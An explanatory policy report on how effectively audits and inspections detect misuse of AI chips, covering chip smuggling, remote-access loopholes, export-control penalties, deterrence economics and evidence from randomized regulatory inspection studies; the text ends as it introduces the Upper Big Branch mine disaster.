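# How effective are audits and inspections at detecting misuse of AI compute?

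## What counts as misuse of AI compute, and what an inspection can show

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. Audits and inspections check where these chips are, who controls them and what they are computing. The most capable systems need very large numbers of chips, and only a few companies design these chips, so governments have come to treat them much like other sensitive goods. Sellers need permission to ship them to certain countries and customers, and officials sometimes travel to check whether a shipment is where it should be. How often these checks catch a violation depends on the type of violation and on how many separate steps must succeed before anyone is penalised.

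### Chips, servers, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that began in video games, and the American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones. Buyers usually buy chips already mounted in servers, with several chips in each. Some of these servers hold only a handful of chips, yet weigh several thousand pounds and are about the size of a refrigerator (GZERO Media, 2026). Engineers connect many servers with fast network links so that they can work on one job together, forming a cluster, which Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* calls an AI supercomputer. A data centre is the building around it, with the power supply and cooling, and one building may house several clusters with different tenants.

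An inspector may be looking for something as large as a data center or as small as a shipment of servers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, a site for the AI company OpenAI, will need $32 billion and a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, into China. The smugglers allegedly moved them with forklifts and shipping containers.

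The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second is a speed, and total FLOP is the amount of computation that went into a training run. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip of 2022, manages at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, complete 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand of the same chips would get there in 1,000 days. So somebody who walks through the building and counts chips can work out the top speed, but not the total, which depends on how long and how hard the chips ran. (US export rules use a related measure of speed, total processing performance or TPP, which in essence multiplies a chip's operations per second by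 the length in bits of the numbers it handles.)

### Three kinds of misuse

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sorts checks by whether they establish where the chips are, who is using them or what they are being used for. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, divides the problem the same way. A violation can involve any one of these without the other two, and evidence that exposes one kind of misuse may not help detect another.

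Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or owner that the rules do not permit. Site visits are better suited to detecting diversion than other kinds of misuse because it leaves physical traces, such as gaps in a rack, a serial number that turns up in the wrong country, or a shipment that never reached the address on the invoice. The inspector still needs to know which model is in the rack and which licence covers it, because the presence of an American chip in China does not prove a crime. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, American chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Any chip delivered under such an approval would be there lawfully.

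Access by a forbidden customer is harder to detect because no chip has to move. The customer may own the chips through a subsidiary in a third country. US rules cover this case. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, bases the licence requirement on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the chips go. The customer may instead rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, which is called remote access. An inspector who counts the servers in that data centre will find all of them in place. The evidence of either arrangement is in ownership filings, rental contracts, payments and login records.

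Forbidden use means that the right company holds the chips in the right place but uses them for work that the rules prohibit. The American rules of 2022 restricted chips for supercomputers in China. A policy statement of May 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treats training AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. Proposals for international agreements would also count large undeclared training runs as misuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts compute use as large-scale when it amounts to what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. It notes that a violator could hide such a run in a data centre that inspectors know about, build a secret one, or declare the run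 and lie about its contents. Permitted and forbidden runs look alike to an inspector walking through a data centre. To tell them apart, the inspector needs records from the chips, measurements such as power use, or people who know what is being run and are willing to talk.

### Rules in force and rules on paper

Inspectors today mainly enforce American export controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published that October, required a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and set a presumption that officials would refuse most applications. BIS strengthened the controls in October 2023. In January 2026, it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A November 2026 rule then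 required licences for some remote access.

These changes alter what counts as misuse. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rental contract that an auditor would once have passed may now need a licence. Any statistic about violations found in a given year therefore has to be interpreted using that year's rules.

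Limits on training itself, agreed between states and checked by outsiders, exist only as proposals. Baker and colleagues describe hypothetical rules, such as regular safety tests of the largest models, public disclosure of training compute, and halts to development when a model poses unmanageable risks. They add that many of the technologies for checking such rules have yet to be built or stress-tested. One scheme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would require states to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and to set up another data centre that both sides trust. These limits have no enforcement record, so the available evidence comes from designs, laboratory tests and comparisons with older treaties.

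### Audits, inspections and who carries them out

An audit examines records and systems, such as invoices, customs forms, ownership filings, customer lists and usage logs, while an inspection examines a physical site. The two fail in different ways, though people often use the words interchangeably. Someone can forge a record without touching a server, and an auditor who never visits the site will not notice. An inspector sees the actual objects, but only those in the room on the day of the visit.

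The Megaspeed case shows how much the difference can matter. In 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the Singapore-based cloud company's premises and questioned an executive. US authorities are investigating the company for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times reports that Singapore's authorities did not find enough evidence to charge the executive and let her go. Singapore's prime minister has since told reporters that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia went to other countries and never entered Singapore. If so, no inspection in Singapore could have counted the chips, and any evidence held there was in documents.

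Some methods fall between the two. Avellar discusses location checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, and video walkthroughs that an auditor directs remotely, which cost less than a visit but are easier to stage. She regards on-site inspection as effective but so labour-intensive that it makes sense mainly for high-risk exports. She would use the cheaper methods first and follow up with a visit when something looks odd.

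Government officers and the makers of chips and servers are two of the four kinds of inspector that might do this work. Government officers have legal powers, but they depend on the host country when they work abroad, and there are few of them relative to the number of chips in circulation. Chip and server makers know their own products and already have a relationship with the buyer. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to join in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that these checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and at Super Micro, a server maker, whose incentive is to sell.

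Independent auditing firms could provide more inspectors than a government agency can afford. Avellar proposes that BIS accredit them, but no system for doing so exists yet. The January 2026 rule calls for independent third-party testing of a chip's performance and security in the United States before export, but this testing cannot show where the chip ends up. An international inspection body is only a possibility. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has no power to punish states, but it reports apparent non-compliance to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

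### From a violation to a consequence

Whoever does the inspecting, several things have to happen in sequence before a violation comes to light. The chips or the site must be on the list from which inspectors choose; the share that is on it is the coverage. The inspectors must pick that entry (the selection probability). Having arrived, they must see the violation for what it is (the recognition probability). Then they must report it truthfully. If each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chances multiply:

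detection probability = coverage × selection × recognition × truthful reporting

A report of misuse has consequences only if someone follows it up. The chance of a consequence is therefore the detection probability multiplied by a fifth figure, the chance of follow-up. Avellar makes the same distinction, writing that her mechanisms detect violations and need follow-up investigations.

Suppose 10,000 sites are breaking the rules. The values in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

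| Step | Invented probability | Violations left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The site is on the list | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| Inspectors select it this year | 0.05 | 400 |
| They recognise the violation | 0.5 | 200 |
| They report it truthfully | 0.9 | 180 |
| Someone follows up | 0.8 | 144 |

Together, these values give a detection probability of 1.8% and a 1.4% chance of a consequence, so more than 98 in 100 violators face no consequence. Only the selection rate looks very bad on its own, and an agency might well defend it on grounds of cost.

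Doubling the number of visits raises selection to 0.10 and doubles the result to 2.9%. Doubling recognition from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect but would probably cost less, because twice as many visits means roughly twice the staff and travel, whereas better recognition might come from a serial-number reader or a week of training. Even if inspectors visited every site on the list, twenty times the original number, the chance of a consequence would rise only to 29%, because the other links can still fail. If recognition is zero, the chance of a consequence is zero whether inspectors make 400 visits or 8,000.

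Zero is not a far-fetched value, since recognition depends on the kind of misuse as well as on the inspector. Someone who counts servers competently might recognise half of all diversions, very few forbidden tenants, and no forbidden training runs whatever. The same visit then has three different detection probabilities. Active deception lowers them further. In one American case prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. An inspector who took the dummies for the real thing would have filed an honest report that all was well. (Recognition is also only worth having if false alarms are rare. An inspector who accuses everybody recognises every violation.)

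Coverage and truthful reporting are also weak links. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way of knowing who possessed AI chips after export. Concentrating on the largest data centres would not solve this. The 13 large American data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) held only about 15% of the world's delivered AI computing power in late 2025, so if inspectors listed only those sites, the first factor in the multiplication would be 0.15. Violators also won't spread themselves evenly between listed and unlisted sites. A list might contain 80% of all chips but a much smaller share of the smuggled ones, and detection depends on that smaller share. GZERO Media relays a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of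 conspiring with the smugglers. If a court upholds those accusations, the probability of truthful reporting from the visits in question was near zero.

Baker and colleagues reason that a violator who wants to avoid capture will take the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If smuggling carried a 1.8% chance of detection and renting through a front company 0.2%, a company that could do either would face a 0.2% chance, and doubling warehouse visits would not change that. The researchers allow for exceptions, such as when the least-watched route is very expensive or when someone spreads small violations over several routes. The general point seems to fit what has happened with chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described cloud-based remote access as a path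 of least resistance for restricted companies trying to get around controls on physical exports.

The number of visits, which is the figure agencies and companies find easiest to publish, therefore shows little on its own. It bears only on the selection link, and even there it needs a denominator, since 500 visits are 5% of a list of 10,000 sites but 0.5% of a list of 100,000. The count can rise while detection falls if the extra visits go to cooperative customers who are easy to reach, or if inspectors rush to fit them in.

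## How the risk of being caught and punished changes behaviour

Inspectors who miss most violations can still prevent some, because a company may decide not to break the rules if it expects to be caught and punished. This effect, called deterrence, depends on how likely punishment is, how severe it is, and what the potential violator believes about both. Deterrence is hard to measure because a smuggler who decides not to smuggle leaves no record of that decision.

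### Becker's calculation

*Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker (1974; first published 1968), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In this model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their motives.

Call the gain from a violation G, the penalty in money F and the chance of punishment p. Becker defines p as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, so it covers the whole chain from listing a site to following up a report. Suppose that the authorities also confiscate the gain from anyone they punish. A smuggler then keeps G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome, he stays out when p × F is larger than (1 − p) × G, which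 rearranges to

p > G / (G + F)

A smuggler who could gain $50 million or lose $150 million therefore stays out only if p is above 50/200, or 25%. (In Becker's own formula the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. The condition is then p > G/F, and the same smuggler stays out only if the risk is above one in three.)

In the previous section's invented example, 144 of 10,000 violators faced a consequence. Even if all 144 received the full penalty, F would have to be more than 9,856/144, or about 68, times the gain to deter a risk-neutral violator. For the smuggler who gains $50 million, that means a penalty of about $3.4 billion. Repeated smuggling makes little difference. After 20 shipments at those odds, he has about a 25% chance of having been punished at least once, but he also has 20 gains to offset the penalty.

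Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state would do best to cut p almost to zero and raise F to compensate, because catching people takes staff and equipment, whereas a bigger fine costs the state almost nothing. He doubted that real offenders are risk-neutral. He quoted a British judge, Lord Shawness, who considered certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment". In the model, only people who like risk respond more to a rise in p than to the same percentage rise in F. Cautious people respond more to the rise in F, and risk-neutral people respond equally to both. Early studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which Becker cites, usually found that p had the larger effect.

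Those crimes included robbery and car theft, and a company that exports servers may weigh risks differently from the people who commit them. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, earlier research on regulated firms had estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them. Becker added in a later lecture that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. A $3.4 billion fine would be ruinous if imposed on the wrong company.

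### What US law can take from a smuggler

The maximum civil penalty for a US export violation is about $374,000, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. This was twice the value of the transactions, the maximum allowed, and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history.

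If the $50 million smuggler makes his profit on a consignment worth $100 million, the maximum civil penalty is $200 million, and he is deterred only if p is above 20%. For a profit that is a fraction m of the transaction's value, the threshold is m/(m + 2). At a 1.44% chance of punishment, the maximum civil penalty would deter only people who expected to make less than about 3% on the deal, and it seems unlikely that anyone would smuggle for so little.

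David Peters, the BIS official in charge of enforcement, has complained that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". Alvarez & Marsal report that he has asked Congress to raise the $374,000 figure towards the $1.2 million allowed under the law on arms exports. If Congress left the twice-the-value rule alone, even a $1.2 million figure would apply only to transactions worth less than $600,000. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case cost roughly $540,000 each, so for AI hardware the reform would affect sales of a single server but make almost no difference to larger sales.

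F includes prison as well as fines, because deliberate violations can bring criminal charges. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the earnings the prisoner loses to the value he puts on his freedom. Somebody who would pay $5 million to avoid each year in prison would treat a ten-year sentence as a $50 million penalty. Adding that to the $150 million fine in the first example lowers the threshold from 25% to 20%. A prison sentence lowers the threshold more when the smuggler is too poor to pay the full fine. If he has only $10 million, the threshold is 50/60, or 83%, with the fine alone, and about 45% with the sentence as well.

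Punishment deters less when it comes years after the violation. Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conduct between 2015 and 2020, and its penalties and forfeitures came to about $140 million. A smuggler profits immediately and is punished later, if at all. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, a five-year wait raises the 25% threshold to 40%, and a ten-year wait raises it to 65%. BIS wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. This would let it punish more violations, but the additional punishments would be the most delayed.

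The fine can be smaller than the other losses from being caught, or than the sales lost by obeying the rules. A supplier may cut the violator off, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and investors may sue, as Super Micro's did about a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder. Applied Materials worried that obeying the rules by waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year in sales at risk, according to settlement papers cited by the compliance-research company Kharon (2026). The eventual penalty was about a quarter of that. The comparison is loose because sales are not profit. It also doesn't show that the company gambled on a small penalty, since BIS attributed the violations to a misreading of the rules. Still, a competitor who read the settlement could conclude that the penalty was small compared with the sales at risk.

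### Deterring the violator and deterring everyone else

Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the party that received it, and general deterrence is the effect on others who hear about it. An agency that can reach only a small share of the companies it regulates depends heavily on general deterrence. Decent evidence on the size of this effect comes from paper mills and workplace safety.

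*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report each month how much of two common water pollutants they released. Over that period, the mills committed 423 violations, and regulators carried out 2,132 inspections and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000. For each fine, Shimshack and Ward used a model to compare the state's predicted violation rate in the following year with and without the fine. They adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for regulators visiting suspect mills more often.

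One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this was general deterrence. The effect shared by every mill in the state was a 64% reduction, and including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the total only to 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on any mill. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine.

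The mills reported their own emissions, so fines might have led them to underreport. Shimshack and Ward checked for this and found that reported compliance after a fine was much the same whether or not an inspector was present. Other causes are harder to rule out, because regulators do not issue fines at random. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways that mills notice, and these may explain some of the drop in violations. Violations were also rare to begin with, occurring at a little over 2% of mills in an average month.

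*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) comes closer to an experiment. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, adopted a national policy of issuing press releases about inspections that led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that the local newspaper is more likely to hear about it, so Johnson could compare what happened in the area around each.

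A penalty just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. When OSHA later inspected other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, it found an average of 0.40 fewer violations if the nearby penalty had been above the cutoff. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations against an average of 2.3, or a fall of 73%. The margin of error is wide, and Johnson's figures are consistent with a reduction of only 0.4. The effect was weaker over longer distances, at about 0.7 fewer violations within 50 kilometres, and in a 2017 draft Johnson found no effect in other sectors. He calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

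The evidence on the named workplaces themselves is less clear. Workplaces just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.6, which could easily be due to chance.

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year and the fines are modest, so by Becker's formula the threat should deter very little. Yet press releases had a large effect. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared their own workers might leave or demand higher pay if they learned of the hazards. A press release sharply reduced violations at nearby workplaces where labour unions were strong, but he found no effect where they were weak. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA said that company lawyers had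 described their clients as more worried about appearing in a press release than about the fine. Publicity raised F by adding penalties that the regulator could not impose itself.

This is directly relevant to sellers of chips, servers and cloud computing, whose customers, investors and suppliers might react to bad news. It is less relevant to smugglers. Regulators knew where the paper mills were, and the mills reported most of what regulators needed to know, under threat of criminal penalties for lying. Enforcement was weakest at follow-up, and a fine gave the mills new information about that. Most hidden diversions never reach the follow-up stage, and a smuggler who reads about someone else's fine may reasonably conclude that it matters only to people whose diversions are discovered.

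### Real risk and perceived risk

Deterrence depends on how likely violators think they are to be caught, which may be far from the true probability. An agency that quietly doubles its detection rate will catch more people but will deter nobody new until potential violators learn of the change. An agency can also deter people for a while by publicising one dramatic case, even if its detection rate has not changed.

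The perceived risk of being caught fades over time. Shimshack and Ward describe mills as raising their estimate of the risk when they see a neighbour fined and lowering it when violations go unpunished. The 64% reduction in the first year after a fine shrank to about 27% in the second. Smugglers presumably learn in the same way, and one who has seen 20 shipments arrive safely has better evidence about his own risk than he could get from any press release. An agency that wants to keep the perceived risk high needs a steady supply of real cases, so it has to keep detecting violations.

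### What the chip prosecutions show

According to Business Today, the US departments of Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement that six investigations under the Trump administration had led to charges against 17 defendants over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Commerce also claimed that financial penalties in export-control cases had reached new highs, an 18-fold increase over the Biden administration.

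The count shows that some violations come to light and that prosecutors act on them, so p is above zero. But the count isn't enough to calculate p, because a charge is an allegation and Becker's p is the probability of conviction. Even if a court convicted all 17, the rate would depend on how many people were smuggling. It would be 17% if there were 100 smugglers, which is close to the thresholds worked out above, but less than 1% if there were 2,000.

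A rising number of prosecutions is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that investigators have become better at finding smugglers or that there are more smugglers to find. More agents also produce more cases, and BIS received a $44 million increase in its enforcement budget for the 2026 fiscal year. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because there would be no prosecutions if everyone were deterred or if investigators detected no smuggling.

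The claim about penalties covers export controls in general, and the large cases that Miller & Chevalier describe have little to do with smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials sold factory equipment, and Cadence sold design software. Bosch, the German engineering company, received a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and automotive software. One case can also dominate a total. Applied Materials paid about 98% of the money from the four penalties that Kharon lists for January to April 2026, and the other three companies paid around $1.5 million each. An 18-fold rise based on settlements like these is some evidence of how BIS treats large, identifiable companies with assets to seize, but weak evidence of how it treats someone who ships servers through a front company.

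A better sign of deterrence might be the price of smuggling. If middlemen believed the risk had risen, most would want more money, and some would leave the trade. The premium on smuggled chips also moves with demand in China and with how many chips the US government lets companies sell there legally, so an analyst would have to account for both first.

### State backing and middlemen

Becker's model assumes that the smuggler makes the decision, keeps the profit and bears the punishment. None of these assumptions need hold when a government wants chips for its own programmes. The government may value a shipment far above the market price. If the gain rises from $50 million to $500 million while the penalty (F) stays at $150 million, the chance of punishment needed to deter smuggling rises from 25% to 77%. If the government also repays its agents for any fine, F falls to zero and no chance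 of punishment below 100% is enough to deter them.

A government can also lower the chance that violators are caught and punished, by refusing to hand over suspects or by telling companies not to cooperate. Beijing has instructed Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and a trade lawyer interviewed by Kharon expects this to make it harder for exporters to find out from Chinese distributors who the final customers are. Beijing gave the instruction in response to US measures against oil refineries, and it does not show that the Chinese government backs chip smuggling. But it may well deprive investigators of evidence in chip cases too.

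Middlemen weaken the model even without a government behind them, because the person who gains from the shipment is not the person who risks prison. In one indictment from March 2026, prosecutors allege that two Americans and a Chinese national used a front company in Thailand to obtain chips for illegal shipment to China. A middleman for whom arrest would be as bad as losing $20 million would need a fee of only about $300,000 to make the job worthwhile at a 1.44% risk of arrest. If better enforcement raised the risk to 25%, he would need about $6.7 million. A buyer who gained $50 million from the shipment could pay that fee and keep most of the gain.

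The buyer's own risk is losing the goods. If he pays $100 million for chips that are worth $150 million to him, he gives up when more than one shipment in three fails to arrive. If a middleman is arrested six months after delivery, the buyer only has to find another one. Seizing chips in transit therefore deters him more than prosecuting whoever carried them, and so would anything that made diverted chips unusable. Publicity is also less likely to deter him. The mills and workplaces that responded so strongly to a neighbour's punishment had fixed addresses and reputations to protect, whereas the owners of a front company can close it after three shipments and register another.

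## Whether more frequent inspection reduces violations

The most direct way to raise the chance of catching violators is to inspect more sites more often. There is little direct evidence on whether this works for AI chips, but economists have measured the effects of inspections on workplaces, factories and importers, in some cases after a regulator agreed to choose its targets at random. An inspection usually improves the inspected firm's behaviour. Raising the overall number of inspections has had weaker effects, and can achieve very little when a company has learned to hide violations from inspectors.

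### Why simple comparisons mislead

Regulators send inspectors where they expect trouble, so inspected sites tend to look worse than uninspected ones even when inspection works. Suppose 100 factories have 10 injuries a year each and another 100 have 2. An agency inspects 80 of the more dangerous factories and 20 of the safer ones, and each inspection cuts a factory's injuries by 10%. The inspected factories then average about 7.6 injuries a year and the uninspected ones 3.6, so comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that inspection roughly doubles injuries.

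Comparing the same factory before and after a visit can mislead in the opposite direction. In his testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) points out that injury rates usually fall back after a sudden jump. If the jump prompted the inspection, the rate would usually fall even if the inspection achieved nothing. Inspectors also often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and order it to keep a better one, after which recorded injuries rise although the work is no more dangerous. Levine notes that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

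Counts of violations have a similar flaw, because more visits find more violations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules and inspectors recognise half the violations they examine. A hundred randomly chosen visits would find about 10 violations, and 200 visits would find about 20, even if no site changed its behaviour. If the extra visits persuaded a quarter of the violators to stop, inspectors would still find about 15, and the agency would report a 50% rise in violations.

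Choosing which factories to inspect by lottery removes the bias in who gets inspected. The inspected and uninspected factories will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the inspections. The researcher also needs an outcome that inspection does not distort, so the inspectors' own count of violations is unsuitable unless someone examines both groups in the same way.

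### What a visit does to the firm that receives it

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA did not inspect. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to file those claims differently.

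Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine told the committee that the team had evidence the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period it studied. The researchers detected no harm to sales, employment, pay or credit ratings, and 4.4% of the inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Levine put the savings to employers and insurers at between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection over five years. Most of the savings come from avoiding indirect costs, such as lost production, which he estimated from a survey of business executives.

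Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review with the same title treats it as a weaker design. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Cal/OSHA may have randomly selected some of those firms for inspection and then not inspected them. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate.

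A larger study of the federal regulator by the same three economists did have the full list. OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, and the sample covered 13,251 of them between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that over roughly four years, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspection had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard. About 80% of the chosen workplaces received a visit, which makes the reduction per visit about 4%, or 0.8 injuries.

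Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection in the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9% rather than 4%. The longer period explains some of the gap. Within the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not chosen, which made the two groups more alike, and the 4% figure does not correct for this. On either estimate, an inspection prevents a small share of injuries, though at OSHA's average cost of $3,400 a visit, that may be excellent value. The effect on violations could be larger than the effect on injuries, since many accidents happen without anybody breaking a rule.

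An experiment by Norway's environmental agency measured violations directly. In 2007 the agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, which it had previously investigated only after a tip. It drew firms at random from a list of about 2,000 importers of Asian electronics, toys, construction products and similar goods. Telle (2012), who helped the agency set up the experiment, analysed 534 audits from the first three rounds in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*. The published version, Telle (2013), reached the same conclusions.

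Auditors found violations at 41% of firms that had not been audited the year before, but at only 26% of those that had. The violation rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit from an official, but only 12 points lower after a self-audit, in which the firm filled in the same form and mailed it back. Self-audits also missed many violations. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while only 30% of self-auditing firms returned forms that revealed one. The agency had assigned the two types of audit at random, so the underlying violation rates should have been about the same. Some firms may have omitted violations out of ignorance rather than deceit, but the gap suggests that Nvidia's practice of asking server buyers to certify their own use could also miss misuse.

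### What a higher inspection rate does to everyone else

The California study could not measure general deterrence, the effect of inspections on firms that inspectors have not visited. The Norwegian agency tested this effect by sending a letter to randomly selected importers before the audits started. The letter said that the agency would audit more firms and could report serious violations to the police, and it listed the main legal duties.

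The letter announcing more audits had no detectable benefit. Auditors found violations at 41% of the firms that had received it and 33% of those that had not, a difference small enough to be chance. The agency did increase audits as announced, from almost none to between 8% and 10% of importers in each round.

Telle suspects that the agency's practice of giving warnings first explains the result. Norwegian violators normally received a letter with a deadline to fix the problem, and only firms that ignored it faced penalties. A firm that expects a second chance has no reason to spend money on compliance until someone finds a violation, and may even prefer not to learn the rules. This would explain why firms did not respond to the threat of an audit but responded strongly to an actual one. Telle could not rule out that firms never read the letter threatening an audit, or did not believe it.

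Telle cites a similar result from tax enforcement, a Danish experiment in which letters told some taxpayers that they had a 50% or even a 100% chance of an audit. They declared more income, but the increase was surprisingly small. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004), an earlier study of Norwegian polluters, found that minor violations were common where enforcement was lax, while serious violations, for which the threat of punishment was more credible, were less common. Inspectors visited these firms less than once a year, so the frequency of visits alone does not explain why serious violations were less common.

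*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiment on inspection frequency. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to increase inspections at 481 plants chosen at random from a sample of 960 heavy polluters. Each of the 481 had a guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled inspections relative to the other 479 plants. J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, describes the design on a page of the same title.

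Compliance rose only slightly, even though the regulator had the power to close a plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits went to randomly selected plants. Many of these were presumably only moderately over the limit, and the regulator was unlikely to use such drastic penalties against them.

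To separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of how targets were chosen, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator and the plants behave and fitted it to the experimental data. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution. So the experiment is good evidence that extra random visits do little when an agency is already watching the worst offenders, but it doesn't show that extra visits to plants chosen by the regulator would have done as little.

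Older research is more favourable to inspection. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed studies of pollution control and concluded that enforcement substantially reduces violations and emissions. Most of that evidence came from comparisons without random assignment, and they acknowledged that strategic behaviour by firms and regulators might bias it. They also reviewed monitoring and enforcement as a whole, in which an inspection is often only the first step towards an order or a fine. A later survey of pollution, safety and tax, co-written by Shimshack, also found important deterrent effects, but found that deterrence has limits and cannot explain all of firms' behaviour.

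Inspections give firms reason to worry about the cost of correcting violations, which can exceed the fine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections in fiscal year 2011, and companies paid $168 million in fines, or under $9,000 per inspection. The agency's enforcement actions also required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, or roughly $1 million per inspection. A few very large cases probably account for much of both totals.

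### The Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and injured two. It was the largest coal mine disaster in the United States in 40 years. Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, operated the mine, and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) regulated it.

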